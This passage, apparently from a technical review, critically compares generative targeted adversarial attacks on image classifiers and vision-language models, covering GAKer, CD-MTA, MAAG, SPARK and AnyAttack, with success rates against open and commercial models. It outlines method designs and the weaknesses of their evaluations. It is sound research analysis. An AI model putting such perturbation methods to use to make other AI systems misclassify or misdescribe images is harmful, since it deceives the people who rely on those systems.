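Some of the gap between known and unseen classes probably comes from how they were tested. For each known class, Sun and colleagues used one target image, the one with the lowest classification loss in the training set. GAKer was trained on the lowest-loss images, so its training had included that exact target. For unseen classes, they drew the target at random from ten low-loss images in the validation set. The known classes were also chosen to differ from one another, which gave them an advantage. Testing known classes with new images would show how much of the gap is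 due to the class rather than the image.

Gonçalves and colleagues don't report CD-MTA's success rate on known classes, so the gap between its known and unseen classes is unknown. On unseen classes, CD-MTA beats GAKer on all nine classifiers with all three surrogates. Its average success rate over the eight victims is 27.9% with ResNet-50, 28.5% with DenseNet-121 and 19.1% with VGG-19, compared with 13.8%, 13.8% and 6.8% for GAKer. These figures come from the May 2025 version of the paper, which was revised in November.

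The VGG-19 average for GAKer is corrected for an apparent copying error in the CD-MTA paper, which lists GAKer at 2.28% on ViT and 10.20% on DeiT with this surrogate. In Sun and colleagues' table, those figures are GAKer's rate on CLIP and its average over all models. The correct rates are 0.51% on ViT and 2.55% on DeiT. The error understates CD-MTA's lead over GAKer on DeiT, which is 9.6 points rather than 1.9. The CD-MTA paper's row for C-GSP contains the same error.

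Gonçalves and colleagues copied many of GAKer's rates instead of measuring them, so the test conditions may not match. They don't say whether they chose their test images for low classification loss. The default surrogate in their released code is VGG-19 with batch normalisation, according to tgoncalv's code page, *Cross-Domain Multi-Targeted Attack (CD-MTA)*, whereas Sun and colleagues specify only "VGG-19".

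CD-MTA's lead over GAKer is probably still real. Sun and colleagues' table doesn't include EfficientNet or GoogLeNet, so GAKer's rates on these two models must be new measurements. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, CD-MTA leads by 34.8 points on EfficientNet and 7.4 on GoogLeNet. Which part of the design is responsible is less clear, because CD-MTA also trained for longer, 50 epochs compared with GAKer's 20.

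### An iterative attack as a yardstick

Iterative attacks have no training targets, so the distinction between known and unseen classes doesn't apply to them. As long as the surrogate has an output for "viaduct", an iterative attack can raise that output directly. Sun and colleagues ran the iterative attack SU for 300 steps per image on the 200 known classes. The table compares those results with the two generators' results on unseen classes. The figures are percentages, averaged over the six victims that all three methods share for each surrogate.

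| Surrogate | SU | GAKer, unseen classes | CD-MTA, unseen classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 47.5 | 14.2 | 26.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 36.1 | 13.8 | 26.3 |
| VGG-19 | 13.1 | 6.0 | 17.1 |

SU has an advantage because the 200 classes are probably easier than the other 800. Even so, an attacker with ResNet-50 and enough time would probably do better on an unseen ImageNet class with an iterative attack than with either generator. The generators' main advantage here is speed. They could be more useful when the surrogate has no output for the target class, because then the attacker can't use SU's loss.

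### Robustly trained victims

Unseen classes are much harder to target than known ones on adversarially trained classifiers. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, GAKer succeeds 24% to 36% of the time for known classes on four such classifiers, but only 3% to 6% of the time for unseen classes.

Gonçalves and colleagues tested attacks with unseen target classes against a different set of robust classifiers. Against a ResNet-50 trained on adversarial examples with ℓ2-limited perturbations, CD-MTA reached 8.3% and GAKer 0.1%. Against a version trained with an ℓ∞ limit, the kind these attacks use, CD-MTA reached only 0.3%. Against a classifier trained on ImageNet pictures with altered textures, CD-MTA reached 14.2% and GAKer 4.8%, so CD-MTA's perturbations probably depend less on texture alone than GAKer's do.

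### MAAG

A third generator of this kind, which *MAAG* (2025) introduced, mixes the features of the two images in a ratio that depends on the pair:

f = (1 − β) · f_s + β · f_t

Here f_s and f_t are the feature maps of the photograph and the target picture, and β is a single number between 0 and 1 that a small network predicts from each channel's mean and variance. Attention modules then give more weight to certain channels and regions. The main loss is again a cosine distance between the surrogate's features for the perturbed photograph and those for the target picture. Other terms penalise large perturbations and are meant to make the attention modules differ from one another.

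The adaptive ratio β appears to help, since fixing it at 0.5 lowered the success rate for unseen classes on the surrogate from 50.5% to 43.0%. But the learned values mostly fell between 0.2 and 0.4, so 0.5 was a poor choice for comparison. Fixing β at 0.3 would have tested whether it needs to vary from pair to pair.

The main experiment used 300 randomly chosen known classes, 700 unseen ones and a budget of only 8. The table gives success rates (in percent) for unseen classes with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

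| Method | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAKer | 42.1 | 27.1 | 6.7 |
| MAAG | 50.5 | 34.3 | 10.0 |

These rates warrant caution because the same comparison gives MAN, the early label-conditioned generator, 36.2% on the surrogate for unseen classes. With one-hot labels, MAN should do no better than chance, about 0.14% for 700 classes. A version of MAN that took example images could do better, but *MAAG* describes MAN as using class information. If the test somehow made unseen classes easier for MAN, it may have done so for the other methods too.

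GAKer's rates are also surprisingly high. They roughly match those Sun and colleagues report at twice the budget, although a smaller budget normally reduces transfer considerably. The larger number of known classes could partly explain the high rates.

The confidence intervals raise another question. For a success rate p over N attacks, the paper's formula for a 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / N )

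With 30 attacks on each of 700 unseen classes, N is 21,000, and the interval around 50.5% should be ±0.68 points. The paper gives ±1.03, which fits N = 9,000, or 30 attacks on each of 300 classes. The intervals for known classes fit N = 21,000. The researchers may have swapped the two sample sizes when calculating the intervals, or the generator may have been trained on 700 classes and tested on 300, which would be an easier task.

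MAAG's 8.4-point lead over GAKer on the surrogate is still some evidence for its design. The paper doesn't test CD-MTA, and comparing results across papers is unreliable because the budgets and class splits differ.

The target class is ResNet-50's top prediction for 50.5% of MAAG's perturbed images and among its top three for 68.2%, so many failures are near misses. This is consistent with the generator often copying enough from the example image for the surrogate to predict a similar kind of object, but not the exact class.

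### Which features to match

CD-MTA's layer ablation offers the best evidence for its choice of features. Gonçalves and colleagues trained a separate version against each block of ResNet-50 and measured its transfer to the 800 unseen classes. Blocks with 14 × 14 maps worked best, with little difference between them. Shallower blocks, the last blocks (with 7 × 7 maps) and the logits all did worse.

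They explain this as a compromise between early layers, which detect edges and textures that don't distinguish one object from another, and the last layers, which are too specialised in the surrogate's own classes. This is plausible, but moving to a deeper layer changes both how specialised the features are and how precisely they record position. To separate the two effects, one could keep the 14 × 14 layer and average its maps into a single vector before computing the loss. If the success rate fell sharply, the spatial layout would be important in itself.

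*MAAG* reports a different best layer, the last stage of ResNet-50, which has 7 × 7 maps. For unseen classes, matching this stage gave 50.5% on the surrogate, compared with 49.8% for the 14 × 14 stage and 47.2% for the 28 × 28 stage. The last stage was also ahead on all six victims, but by at most 1.2 points over the 14 × 14 stage. The best layer may therefore depend on the rest of the generator.

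There is more agreement that features work better than logits. Adding a loss on the logits slightly lowered MAAG's success rate for unseen classes on every model tested. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review with its own benchmark, found that targeted attacks on intermediate features consistently transfer better than attacks on logits, though its benchmark measures transfer to other models, not to new target classes.

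Several surrogates can also supply the features. When Gonçalves and colleagues trained CD-MTA against VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50 together, its average success rate on unseen classes rose by about 10 points. Some of this gain may come from an easier test, since more of the classifiers in the average were now surrogates. They argue that GAKer can't easily do the same because its design depends on one surrogate's features. However, joining the feature vectors of several surrogates seems feasible.

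### How many classes and pictures

A generator can learn a general copying procedure only if its training covers enough different objects. Sun and colleagues trained GAKer on different numbers of known classes and tested it on the same 500 unseen classes. It did poorly with 10 or 50 known classes but reached 49.45% on the ResNet-50 surrogate with 500 known classes.

The rate with the usual 200 known classes was 41.69%, but it was measured over all 800 unseen classes, so the gain from the additional 300 known classes may be about 8 points or considerably smaller. The number of training pictures per class also stayed the same, so adding classes increased both the amount and the variety of training data. Holding the total number of pictures fixed would show which of the two helps.

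Sun and colleagues also varied the number of target pictures per known class from 1 to 1,300. The success rate was highest with 325 pictures and fell slightly with more. They ranked the pictures by classification loss and took the lowest first, so larger sets also contained more blurred or partly hidden objects. In a separate test with 325 pictures per class, picture quality had a significant effect.

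Training on clear pictures may seem more effective than it is, because Sun and colleagues also used clear pictures in their tests. An attacker with only a poor photograph of the target might do better with a generator trained on poor photographs, but the tests didn't cover this case.

The choice of test pictures also favours GAKer in absolute terms. Sun and colleagues reasonably argue that a real attacker could choose a clear, unobstructed picture. But they chose the pictures using a classifier's loss, which requires a classifier that has already learned the supposedly unseen class.

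The resulting bias is probably small. *MAAG* compared random target pictures with those that a classifier was most confident about. Using the high-confidence pictures raised the success rate for unseen classes from 50.5% to 52.4% on the surrogate and from 28.4% to 30.1% on DenseNet-121. If the effect on GAKer is similar, its rates would be only a few points lower with random pictures.

### Did the surrogate already know the classes?

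Gonçalves and colleagues raise a more serious objection to GAKer. During the attack, GAKer passes the viaduct picture through ResNet-50, which learned to recognise viaducts from labelled pictures. The resulting vector, which GAKer takes as its target code, is the one ResNet-50 uses to tell viaducts from the other 999 classes. They argue that GAKer succeeds on unseen classes largely because this code comes from a network that was trained on those classes, even though GAKer's U-Net was not.

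The surrogate's knowledge can't be enough by itself, because GAKer did poorly when trained on only 10 or 50 classes, even though it received the same kind of vector. The U-Net also has to learn how to turn such vectors into perturbations. This doesn't refute the objection, because GAKer may need the surrogate's knowledge as well as that training.

CD-MTA uses the surrogate only during training. During an attack, the generator's own encoder processes the viaduct picture. This encoder was trained on pictures from the 200 known classes, so no network that has learned the class "viaduct" processes the picture. CD-MTA's higher success rates show that a generator doesn't need the surrogate's features during the attack, which answers the most direct form of the objection.

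CD-MTA's surrogate still influences training, because it also learned all 1,000 classes and its 14 × 14 maps provide the main training loss. Some of the surrogate's channels may respond to rows of arches partly because that helped it recognise viaducts. If a picture of a known class contains arches, the loss rewards CD-MTA for activating the same channels, and the generator can later apply what it learned when the target is a viaduct. Gonçalves and colleagues' statement that CD-MTA uses no pretrained information about the target class is therefore true of the attack but not of the training.

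This indirect help may be modest. A surrogate trained on only the 200 known classes would probably learn many of the same intermediate features, since arches, fur and wheels occur in many classes. The final features, which GAKer uses, are more likely to depend on which classes the surrogate was trained on.

Training ResNet-50 on the 200 known classes alone, training both generators against it, and attacking victims trained on all 1,000 classes would settle the question. If GAKer's success rate fell sharply and CD-MTA's did not, the objection would hold for GAKer but not for CD-MTA. If both fell sharply, both methods would depend on a surrogate trained on the target class. Inkawhich and colleagues had already separated the surrogate's classes from the victim's in their tests of iterative attacks, but neither Sun and colleagues nor Gonçalves and colleagues report an ImageNet test of this kind.

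Nobody appears to have tested a new generator on unseen ImageNet target classes in 2026. The closest recent method, from *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026), attacks classifiers built on pretrained encoders. It trains a generator to reproduce the features that such an encoder computes for a "threat image", so it also copies features instead of raising the score of a class. However, each generator has a single threat image and a new target would require new training, which makes the method closer to a per-class generator than to GAKer or CD-MTA.

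## Classes from other datasets, and other kinds of victim model

Earlier "cross-domain" targeted attacks trained the generator on new images but kept a surrogate trained on the victim's own dataset. Gonçalves and colleagues object to this as data leakage, because the generator's loss depends on data that the attacker supposedly doesn't have.

In CGNC's tests with MS-COCO scenes and comics, for example, Fang and colleagues describe the attacker as knowing nothing about the distribution of the victim's training data. But the surrogate, ResNet-152, and the victim, VGG-16, were both trained on the same ImageNet photographs of classes such as "barometer". Success rates fell, most of all with the comics. These tests show how well the generator handles unfamiliar training images, but not whether it can target an unfamiliar class.

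Gonçalves and colleagues write that TTP and CGNC both use all the images of the supposedly unknown dataset to learn the target classes. This criticism is fair in substance but overstated for CGNC. TTP does need pictures of its target class, but CGNC's generator used no ImageNet photographs in these tests, so information about ImageNet leaked only through the surrogate's parameters. Using such a surrogate is realistic when the victim is an ImageNet classifier, because anyone can download one. It isn't realistic for a company's private face-recognition system, because no public surrogate has learned its classes.

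To avoid the leak, Gonçalves and colleagues trained both CD-MTA and its surrogate on ImageNet and attacked victims trained on seven other datasets. For example, to target a particular model of aircraft, which the surrogate has no output for, the attacker supplies one picture of it from the evaluation set of the victim's dataset.

### What an attack scores by chance

Many of the resulting success rates are so low that they mean little without a chance level. Suppose the victim has K classes and the attack ignores its target code. Let q_j be the share of perturbed images that the victim assigns to class j. If every class is the target equally often for every image, the victim's output matches the target 1/K of the time, whatever that output is:

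success = Σ_j q_j · (1/K) = 1/K

With ten classes, the chance level is 10% whether the victim spreads its outputs over all the classes or puts every image in the same one, because the shares of images in each class add up to 1.

Tests of targeted attacks usually exclude the image's true class as a target, which changes the result. Let a be the share of perturbed images that the victim still classifies correctly. None of these can count as a success. For the others, the output matches one of K − 1 possible targets:

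success = (1 − a) / (K − 1)

With ten classes, this gives 11.1% if the victim is never right, 5.6% if it is right half the time and 1.1% if it is right 90% of the time.

The same success rate can therefore mean very different things. A rate of 6.7% is exactly chance if a ten-class victim misclassifies 60% of the images, because one ninth of those errors would land on the target class by chance. If the victim misclassifies only 10%, two thirds of its errors are the class the attacker wanted. Gonçalves and colleagues report success rates for the seven datasets but not how often the victims still classified the images correctly. They could have measured the chance level directly by scoring the same perturbed images against shuffled targets.

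Both formulas also assume that all targets are equally frequent. In SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, about a fifth of the test images show the digit 1. If the targets followed these frequencies, an attack that always made the victim model predict 1 would score about 20%. Gonçalves and colleagues average over classes, which removes this advantage.

### The seven datasets

The table gives targeted success rates in percent. Each range covers three surrogates (VGG-19, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121) and, for the last three datasets, three victims per surrogate.

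| Dataset | Classes | 1/K | CGNC | GAKer | CD-MTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 10 | 10 | 8.5–9.9 | 3.6–5.0 | 9.0–13.1 |
| STL-10 (similar classes, larger images) | 10 | 10 | 9.8–10.4 | 3.9–4.8 | 5.8–6.7 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 10 | 10 | 9.8–9.9 | 2.0–2.8 | 15.7–19.3 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 100 | 1 | 0.9–1.0 | 0.8–0.9 | 2.9–4.3 |
| FGVC Aircraft | 100 | 1 | 1.7–1.8 | 0.6–1.2 | 5.3–21.1 |
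| Stanford Cars | 196 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2–0.5 | 4.8–18.7 |
| CUB-200-2011 (bird species) | 200 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5–1.6 | 5.9–12.8 |

CD-MTA's results on STL-10 are no evidence that the attack works there, since an attack that ignored the target could score as high. The CIFAR-10 results are only slightly stronger evidence, because two of the three rates exceed 11.1%, the highest expected rate for such an attack, but only by 0.7 and 2.0 points.

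Without the loss on the surrogate's features, CD-MTA fails, scoring 1.7% to 3.1% on CIFAR-10 and 3.6% to 4.5% on STL-10. These scores are a rough lower bound for chance. The full CD-MTA clearly beats them on CIFAR-10, but a failed attack probably leaves the victim correct more often than a working one does, so the right baseline is higher.

On SVHN, CD-MTA is clearly above chance, but by less than the paper suggests. The paper's conclusion reports a lead of up to 17.26 points over earlier methods in cross-domain attacks, which matches the gap on SVHN between CD-MTA's 19.26% and GAKer's 2.00% with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. But GAKer's rate is far below 10%, and CD-MTA is only about 8 points above the 11.1% ceiling.

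The results for birds, cars and aircraft are much more convincing. On the 200 bird species, CD-MTA's success rate is about 12 to 26 times the chance level. A random guess among 8 to 17 species that included the right one would succeed as often, so the attack may often make the victim model predict the right sort of bird, but not reliably the exact species.

Some leakage may remain, because ImageNet and the bird dataset share some species, such as the indigo bunting, so the surrogate had learned a few of the targets. But shared classes can't explain why CD-MTA does better on some datasets than on others. It does worst on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, which overlap with ImageNet far more than the bird dataset does and include dogs, cats, ships and trucks. It does best on aircraft and cars, for which ImageNet has only broad classes such as "airliner" and "sports car".

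Shared features might explain why CD-MTA's attacks transfer to classes from other datasets. Bird, car and aircraft datasets are small, so classifiers for them usually start from parameters trained on ImageNet. If these victim models did too, they probably kept many of the intermediate features that CD-MTA learns to imitate. Gonçalves and colleagues instead credit the spatial detail in CD-MTA's features. Attacking a bird classifier trained from scratch would help to separate the two explanations.

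GAKer works on unseen ImageNet classes but stays close to chance on birds and below 1/K on cars. These results support the objection that it depends on a surrogate trained on the target class, although telling 196 car models apart is also harder than telling a viaduct from a barometer.

CGNC's rates are suspiciously close to 1/K. On CIFAR-10, a rate of 9.9% with the true class excluded would require a victim with only 11% accuracy, whereas GAKer's rates imply an accuracy of at least 55%. Gonçalves and colleagues state that the source and target always come from different classes, but CGNC's rates are consistent with a test that included the true class. CGNC's apparent lead over GAKer on the ten-class datasets is therefore probably an artefact. Its rate on aircraft is nearly twice 1/K, but that may also be an artefact, because it hardly varies between surrogates or victims.

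### Robustly trained classifiers

Papers on these generators often report an average over six "robustly trained" victims, but only two of the six were trained on adversarial examples. Of the other four, all ResNet-50 classifiers, three were trained on stylised images, which keep an object's shape but replace its texture with a painting's, so that the classifier learns to rely on shape. The fourth was trained with AugMix, which blends several altered copies of each photograph. These methods mainly address distorted or unusual images rather than adversarial attacks.

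The table lists the six separately and gives targeted success rates, in percent, for the eight standard known classes. TGAF's figures come from *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks*.

| Victim and its training | CGNC, from Inception-v3 | TGAF, from Inception-v3 | CGNC, from ResNet-152 | TGAF, from ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, adversarial | 24.4 | 39.7 | 22.2 | 27.7 |
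| Inception-ResNet-v2, adversarial | 22.5 | 34.9 | 26.7 | 32.7 |
| ResNet-50, stylised images only | 8.9 | 17.8 | 29.8 | 38.1 |
| ResNet-50, stylised and ordinary images | 40.8 | 64.8 | 79.8 | 84.5 |
| The same, with further fine-tuning | 52.2 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 88.5 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 22.9 | 43.5 | 63.8 | 68.6 |

With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, CGNC succeeds about 80% of the time or more on the two classifiers trained on both stylised and ordinary images. Its average on victims with no special training is only 58.4%. The difference is probably because the two classifiers' architecture, ResNet-50, is similar to the surrogate's. These two classifiers hardly count as defended, and they raise the six-model average considerably. On the two adversarially trained victims alone, CGNC averages about 24% with either surrogate, and TGAF averages 37% with Inception-v3 and 30% with ResNet-152.

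Gonçalves and colleagues tested CD-MTA against newer adversarially trained classifiers, using the 800 unseen ImageNet classes as targets. The next table gives the success rates in percent.

| Surrogate | Stylised only | Stylised and ordinary | With fine-tuning | AugMix | Adversarial, ℓ2 | Adversarial, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 6.6 | 14.8 | 18.1 | 13.5 | 3.1 | 0.15 |
| ResNet-50 | 14.2 | 29.2 | 33.1 | 30.0 | 8.3 | 0.30 |
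| DenseNet-121 | 21.9 | 35.5 | 33.9 | 29.8 | 13.7 | 0.56 |

Adversarial training with an ℓ∞ limit practically stops the attack, whose success rates range from barely above chance to about five times chance. GAKer and CGNC reach no more than 0.13% on this victim.

Training with an ℓ2 limit protects less, as expected, because the attack uses an ℓ∞ budget. If every value in a 224 × 224 colour image changes by 16 out of 255, the perturbation's ℓ2 norm is about 24 when pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1. A common training limit for ImageNet classifiers is 3, so the attack may far exceed the perturbations used to train the victim. GAKer and CGNC still fail on this victim, with success rates between 0.09% and 0.16%.

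Unseen classes do not fully explain the drop from about 30% in the first table to under 1% in the second, because the victim models also differ. The adversarially trained Inception models were trained on perturbations made in a single gradient step, while stronger training uses several. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and unseen classes throughout, GAKer reaches 3% to 6% on the older victims and 0.08% on the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50. None of these papers tests known classes on that newer victim.

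Cleaning the image before classification gives weaker protection, and how much it helps depends on the surrogate model. On VGG-16, Gaussian smoothing cuts TGAF's success rate from 70.6% to 36.6% when the perturbations come from Inception-v3, but only from 65.2% to 58.5% when they come from ResNet-152. JPEG compression at quality 75 lowers the same rates to 46.0% and 57.9%, respectively. Reducing each colour value to five bits has almost no effect.

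### Yes-or-no questions to vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a text prompt and answers in words, so it has no fixed list of classes. Sun and colleagues tested GAKer on two early open models, Qwen-VL and LLaVA. They asked each model whether the image contained the target class and required an answer that began with "Yes" or "No". They worded the question three ways to limit the influence of any one prompt, and asked separately about the original class.

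The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers for unseen target classes, with the iterative attack SU for comparison.

| Attack and surrogate | Qwen-VL | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 8.2 | 7.0 |
| C-GSP, ResNet-50 | 12.5 | 13.9 |
| SU, ResNet-50 | 35.4 | 42.7 |
| GAKer, ResNet-50 | 52.6 | 56.5 |
| GAKer, DenseNet-121 | 54.4 | 60.4 |
| GAKer, VGG-19 | 36.3 | 41.6 |

(The running text of the GAKer paper swaps the two models.)

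GAKer clearly transfers to these models, but a yes-or-no question is a weaker test than classification. A classifier has to rank the target above 999 other classes, whereas the prompt here names the target and the model only has to answer yes. The easier test most likely explains why GAKer, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, succeeds more often on both vision-language models than on ResNet-50 itself, where its rate for unseen classes is 41.7%.

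A model can also answer "yes" to both questions. After GAKer's attack from ResNet-50, LLaVA answered "no" to the question about the original object in only 23.4% of cases, but "yes" to the one about the target in 56.5%. It must therefore have answered "yes" to both for at least 33% of the images, and the corresponding minimum for Qwen-VL is 19%. With a classifier, an attack that left the original class ranked first would count as a failure.

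C-GSP is a better baseline than clean images. Its label code contains no information about unseen classes, so its score of 12% to 14% probably reflects how often these models answer "yes" about any heavily perturbed image. GAKer scores about 40 points higher. Asking the models about a third class, neither the original nor the target, would show how much of that gap is specific to the target.

Sun and colleagues also give a few examples with GPT-4V from March 2024, in which the model described the target instead of the original image. Open-ended descriptions are stronger evidence than answers to a leading question, but there are too few examples to estimate a success rate.

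### AnyAttack

GAKer learned from ImageNet classes. In *AnyAttack*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) trained a generator without classes, using only the images from LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned web images.

Their generator receives only the target picture's embedding, 512 numbers from a CLIP image encoder, and not the photograph to be altered. Each target's single perturbation therefore has to work on any photograph, as in UPSET. In each training step, the generator makes a perturbation for every picture in the batch and adds it to a different, randomly chosen picture. The loss is small if CLIP places the result closer to the intended target than to the other pictures in the batch. A second stage adapts the generator to a smaller dataset, optionally with two additional surrogates.

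The additional surrogates account for much of the attack's strength. In a test of matching images with descriptions, AnyAttack scored 44.8% with them and 17.5% without, while the best iterative baseline scored 24.8%. Finding the exact target is harder. When another CLIP model (ViT-B/16) ranked captions by how well they fitted the perturbed image, the target's own caption came first in 14.8% of cases and in the top ten in 48.0%.

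Zhang and colleagues also report success rates of 31% on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 38% on GPT-4o mini. They showed each model a perturbed image with the target's description and asked whether the text was highly, partially or not relevant. They counted both "highly" and "partially" as success, which makes this test lenient as well. The test used only 100 target images, so the 38% has a standard error of about 5 points. The best baseline reached 28% on GPT-4o mini but only 5% on Gemini.

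### Current vision-language models

AnyAttack failed almost completely in *Beyond Random Starts* (Shahgir, Khan and colleagues, 2026), with average success rates between 0.3% and 1.2% against six newer open models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3-VL. Both the victims and the test are different. The test never mentions the target to the victim, which describes the target picture and the perturbed picture separately, in at most 20 words each. A language model then rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.5 or more counts as success.

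The same paper introduces SPARK, a generator that does much better. SPARK extends GAKer's kind of target code to several surrogates, by joining the feature vectors that three image encoders compute from the target picture. It also takes the photograph as input and improves its perturbation over several passes of one small network:

h ← h + G( x, z, tanh(h), k )

δ = ε · tanh(h)

Here x is the photograph, z the target code, k the pass number and δ the perturbation. The array h starts from random noise. Training rewards every pass for bringing the encoders' features of the perturbed image closer to those of the target picture, so SPARK learns something like the steps of an iterative attack but needs no gradients when it is used.

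Shahgir and colleagues trained it with 800 ImageNet classes and held out the other 200. They also tested it on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives success rates in percent at ε = 16, averaged over the six open models. PRAFAttack is a recent iterative attack that uses the same three encoders.

| Attack | Known classes | Held-out ImageNet classes | ObjectNet |
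|---|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| SPARK, one pass | 42.2 | 31.6 | 14.2 |
| SPARK, four passes | 53.4 | 40.8 | 19.9 |
| PRAFAttack, 300 steps | 61.6 | 58.8 | 43.0 |

PRAFAttack has no training classes, so its 2.8-point loss on the held-out classes reflects how much harder they are in themselves. Four-pass SPARK loses 12.6 points on them, so about 10 points of its loss seem to come from the classes being new to the generator. On ObjectNet, the same comparison gives about 15 points.

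The pairing of classes may explain some of that loss. During training, each source class always came with the same target class, so a photograph of a red fox might always have gone with the target "viaduct". The generator could partly learn to infer the target from the photograph, and this shortcut fails for held-out classes. Random pairings would have avoided the problem.

SPARK's held-out classes are unseen only in the weaker sense, because its encoders were trained on very large image collections that almost certainly included these objects. Such prior exposure is a realistic assumption for general-purpose victims, which are also trained on broad image collections, but it would be less realistic for a specialised model trained on private data.

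The success rates also depend on the judge. On ObjectNet, a stronger, five-encoder version of PRAFAttack scored 53.6% under the usual judge and 68.6% under GPT-6.1 Terra, for the same images and descriptions. The two judges' scores correlate closely, so comparisons between attacks are more reliable than the absolute rates.

Shahgir and colleagues used SPARK against leading commercial models only as the starting point for PRAFAttack with five encoders. The next table gives percentage success rates on held-out ImageNet classes.

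| Victim | Random start | SPARK start |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30.4 | 37.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 41.6 | 47.0 |

Targeted perturbations still transfer to current commercial models, but most of that success comes from the iterative attack, and SPARK adds 5 to 7 points. On ObjectNet, the improvement ranges from 0.9 points on GPT-6.1 Sol to 7.8 on Gemini 4 Argon. Shahgir and colleagues report no results for SPARK alone on these three models.
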